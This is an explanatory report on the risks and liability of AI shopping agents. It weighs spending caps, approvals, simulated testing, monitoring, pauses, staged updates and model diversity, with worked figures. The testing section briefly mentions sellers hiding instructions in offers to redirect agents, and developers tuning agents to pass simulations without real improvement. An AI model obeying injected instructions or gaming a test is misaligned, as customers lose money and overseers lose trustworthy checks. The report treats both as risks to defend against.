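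Under another proposal from the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium, states could license agent providers and require surety bonds, under which another company guarantees to pay customers up to a fixed sum. The bonds would help when a start-up runs out of money, but similar licences for money transfer firms can take two years and cost more than $1 million to obtain across 49 states. A further proposal is for Congress to ban payments from shops that steer an agent's choices, as it bans kickbacks for referrals in mortgage-related services. That would remove a cause of systematic loss, but not the losses from an agent that negotiates badly.

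The industry could also certify agents and keep uncertified ones off the main payment networks. Industry standards can change faster than laws, but the companies that write them may protect their own interests.

Governments had introduced few new liability rules by late 2026. The association expected no immediate federal changes in the United States, and some people at its symposium argued that early rules would stifle innovation. In Britain, The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* says the FCA's ongoing Mills Review will need to address liability. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, has said that traditional rule-making alone cannot keep pace with AI, and Breeden of the Bank of England named consent, disputes and liability among the biggest issues for payments by agents, according to Pinsent Masons. The Paypers' *PPRO forms Local Payments Council for Agentic Commerce*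 reported that in October 2026 European payment schemes outside the card networks joined a council that will work on technical standards for mandates, refunds and liability.

### Caps and approvals

A spending cap reduces the loss when an agent fails. It works best when the payment system enforces it, because an agent can misread or ignore an instruction but cannot spend money that the system blocks. Deutsche Bank and Ant Digital Technologies (2026) recommend separating an agent's decisions from the control of funds in payments between large institutions, drawing on a design from the International Monetary Fund. Under this design, "an agent may propose but cannot extend its own authority", as Ant's president put it. A separate layer checks each proposal against fixed rules before any money moves.

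With a $600 cap, the card declines a $900 television but allows one at $561, even if a careful buyer would have paid $550. To prevent that 2% overpayment, the customer would have to set the cap below $561, which requires knowing the right price to within $11. If the price then rose by 3% for good reasons, the card would decline the purchase.

Caps have other gaps. A limit of $600 per purchase does not stop an agent from buying ten televisions, so the customer needs a weekly limit as well. A cap on a card does not limit what an agent promises by text message, as in the Davos case. Each cap protects only one person, so a million customers with $600 caps could still lose up to $600 million together.

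Requiring customers to approve purchases above a threshold, such as $100, makes large mistakes rarer. It can also reveal a fault shared by many agents. If an update makes agents order two of everything, thousands of people will see two televisions on their approval screens, and some will complain within minutes. But approving orders takes customers' time, and people who approve many orders may stop reading them.

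The threshold leaves smaller purchases unchecked. Payments Dive reported that agents mostly handle repeat and low-value purchases, so most of their orders might fall below a $100 threshold. Lowering it to $10 would catch more mistakes but remove much of the convenience. Sellers could also learn to price just below a common threshold.

### More offers and better tests

Waiting for several offers is a direct remedy for agents that accept the first one. Suppose shops' offers for the same television are spread evenly between $540 and $600. The average lowest price among n independent offers is then

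540 + 60 ÷ (n + 1).

The average price is $570 for a single offer, $555 for the best of three, and about $545 for the best of ten. Waiting for three offers saves $15, and waiting for seven more saves only about another $10. Unlike caps and insurance, waiting for more offers lowers the average price.

The customer waits longer, and shops must answer far more requests that never lead to a sale. A dishonest seller could also send three offers under three names. If sellers have learned to keep prices high together, as in the headphone example, ten offers may be no better than one. Still, a short wait is only a small inconvenience for most shoppers, so developers have few good reasons not to try this approach.

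Testing before release can make many kinds of failure less common. A developer can run a new model through a simulated market, such as the one Bansal and colleagues built, with honest sellers, slow sellers and sellers that hide instructions in their offers. If the agent always accepts the first offer, the developer can fix that behavior before any customer loses money.

A developer needs about 30,000 simulated purchases to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one purchase in 10,000. That may be affordable, but the simulation must also resemble the real market. Fraudsters invent new tricks after the test, and developers may learn to do well in the simulation without making their agents better at shopping. A public test would be harder to game if its products and sellers were secret and changed regularly.

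### Monitoring and pauses

No company currently sees the whole market, so a fault could affect a few customers of every card issuer without looking unusual to any of them. A regulator or neutral body could collect orders, prices and disputes from all the large companies and sort them by the agent's base model and version. If disputes doubled among agents on one model and stayed flat elsewhere, that model would be a likely cause. Monitoring can limit how long losses continue and how far they spread, but it doesn't prevent the first ones.

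A public body could also detect systematic overpayment by regularly comparing what agents paid for the same goods. The main objections to collecting this data concern privacy and competition. Shopping records reveal a great deal about people, and the six banks want each company to see only the data it needs. Sellers that could see one another's latest prices might also find it easier to keep them high. The public body could reduce both risks by publishing only totals, after a delay, while acting on the detailed data itself.

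A pause can stop a fault from spreading. If faulty agents place 10,000 mistaken orders an hour, stopping them after one hour instead of ten prevents 90,000 orders. A pause can also give a shop time to discover that a sudden demand for heaters is false before it places a large order with the manufacturer.

But a needless pause blocks honest orders, and the right trigger is hard to choose. On Forter's network, a trigger based on September's volume would have gone off by late November from ordinary growth alone. An attacker could also fake a surge to shut down a rival's sales on Black Friday. Pausing one model's orders for one product would do less damage than stopping all agents. Pauses on bank transfers need even more care, since savers who cannot move their money may panic.

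### Listings, updates and different models

Shops can make agents' mistakes less alike by shuffling the order of similar products for each visit. The identical products in the ACES example would then sell equally well over time, and a switch to another model would no longer ruin a seller that had relied on its place on the page.

However, shuffling does not remove an agent's bias toward the top row, so the agent will still overpay whenever the expensive lamp lands there. Random order also hurts customers if the shop had put the best products first, and it reduces what shops can earn by selling good positions. Shuffling therefore makes most sense among products of similar quality and price. Agent developers could get some of the same benefit without the shop's help by shuffling the list before their model reads it.

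Staged updates, which reach a small group of users first, limit correlated failures more directly. If agents make a million purchases a day and an update causes another 2% of them to fail at a cost of $100 each, releasing it to everyone costs $2 million on the first day. Releasing it to 1% of users costs $20,000.

Comparing the two groups in a staged release can also reveal faults. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 2%, the developer would need about 2,300 purchases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 2% overpayment with the same probability would take about 1,600 purchases per group, if prices for comparable goods typically vary by 20%. The developer learns the price at once but may not learn that an agent bought the wrong television until the customer returns it a week later, so a one-day staged release could miss the error.

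When an update fixes a security flaw, releasing it slowly leaves most users exposed during the test. Developers could release urgent fixes faster, at the risk of spreading a different fault. Staged releases also don't protect against weaknesses that the old and new versions share.

Spreading purchases across several models could help with those weaknesses. Suppose k models each handle an equal share of a very large number of purchases. The chance that two random purchases used the same model is 1/k, and their failures then have correlation ρ. Otherwise they used different models, and their failures have correlation r. The average correlation is therefore

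ρ/k + r(1 − 1/k).

The table uses the earlier example of a million purchases, each with a 1% chance of losing $100. It assumes that every model fails equally often and that ρ is 0.01. The last column shows the price an insurer would need to charge per purchase to cover expected losses plus a cushion of three standard deviations.

| Models | r | Average correlation | Standard deviation of losses | Price of cover |
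|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 0.01 | $995,000 | $3.99 |
| Four | 0 | 0.0025 | $498,000 | $2.49 |
| Four | 0.006 | 0.007 | $833,000 | $3.50 |
| A very large number | 0.006 | 0.006 | $771,000 | $3.31 |

If the models fail independently of each other, using four of them halves the standard deviation. If r is 0.006, the reduction is only about 16%, and even an unlimited number of models would reduce the standard deviation by less than 23%. How differently the models fail therefore matters most, and adding a fifth model that makes the same mistakes would help little. Nobody has measured r for real purchases, but Kim and colleagues found that rival models often choose the same wrong answer, which is a reason to doubt that r is close to zero.

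Diversity does not change the expected loss if all the models are equally good, and it can raise the loss if they are not. Suppose the best model fails on 1% of purchases and the other three fail on 2%. Spreading a million purchases evenly across all four raises the expected loss from $1 million to $1.75 million. Customers would pay for that increase every year, and it could outweigh the benefit to them unless diversity prevented a failure large enough to disrupt the market.

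More models also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each of four models has a 1% chance of a bad update in a given month, the chance of at least one bad update is nearly 4%. But each bad update would affect only a quarter of purchases, which helps if shops and payment companies can absorb a small shock but not a large one.

In practice, customers don't divide equally among models, so the sum of the models' squared market shares replaces 1/k in the formula. Muse's 53% share of agent orders on Forter's network adds 0.53², or about 0.28, to that sum. Even if every other order had come from a different model, the market would have been no more diverse than one with about 3.6 equal models. If the other 47% had all come from a single rival, the market would have been about as diverse as one with two equal models. A legal limit on market share would increase diversity, but it would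 force some people to give up an agent they prefer. Higher insurance prices for agents on dominant models might have some of the same effect while leaving customers free to choose.
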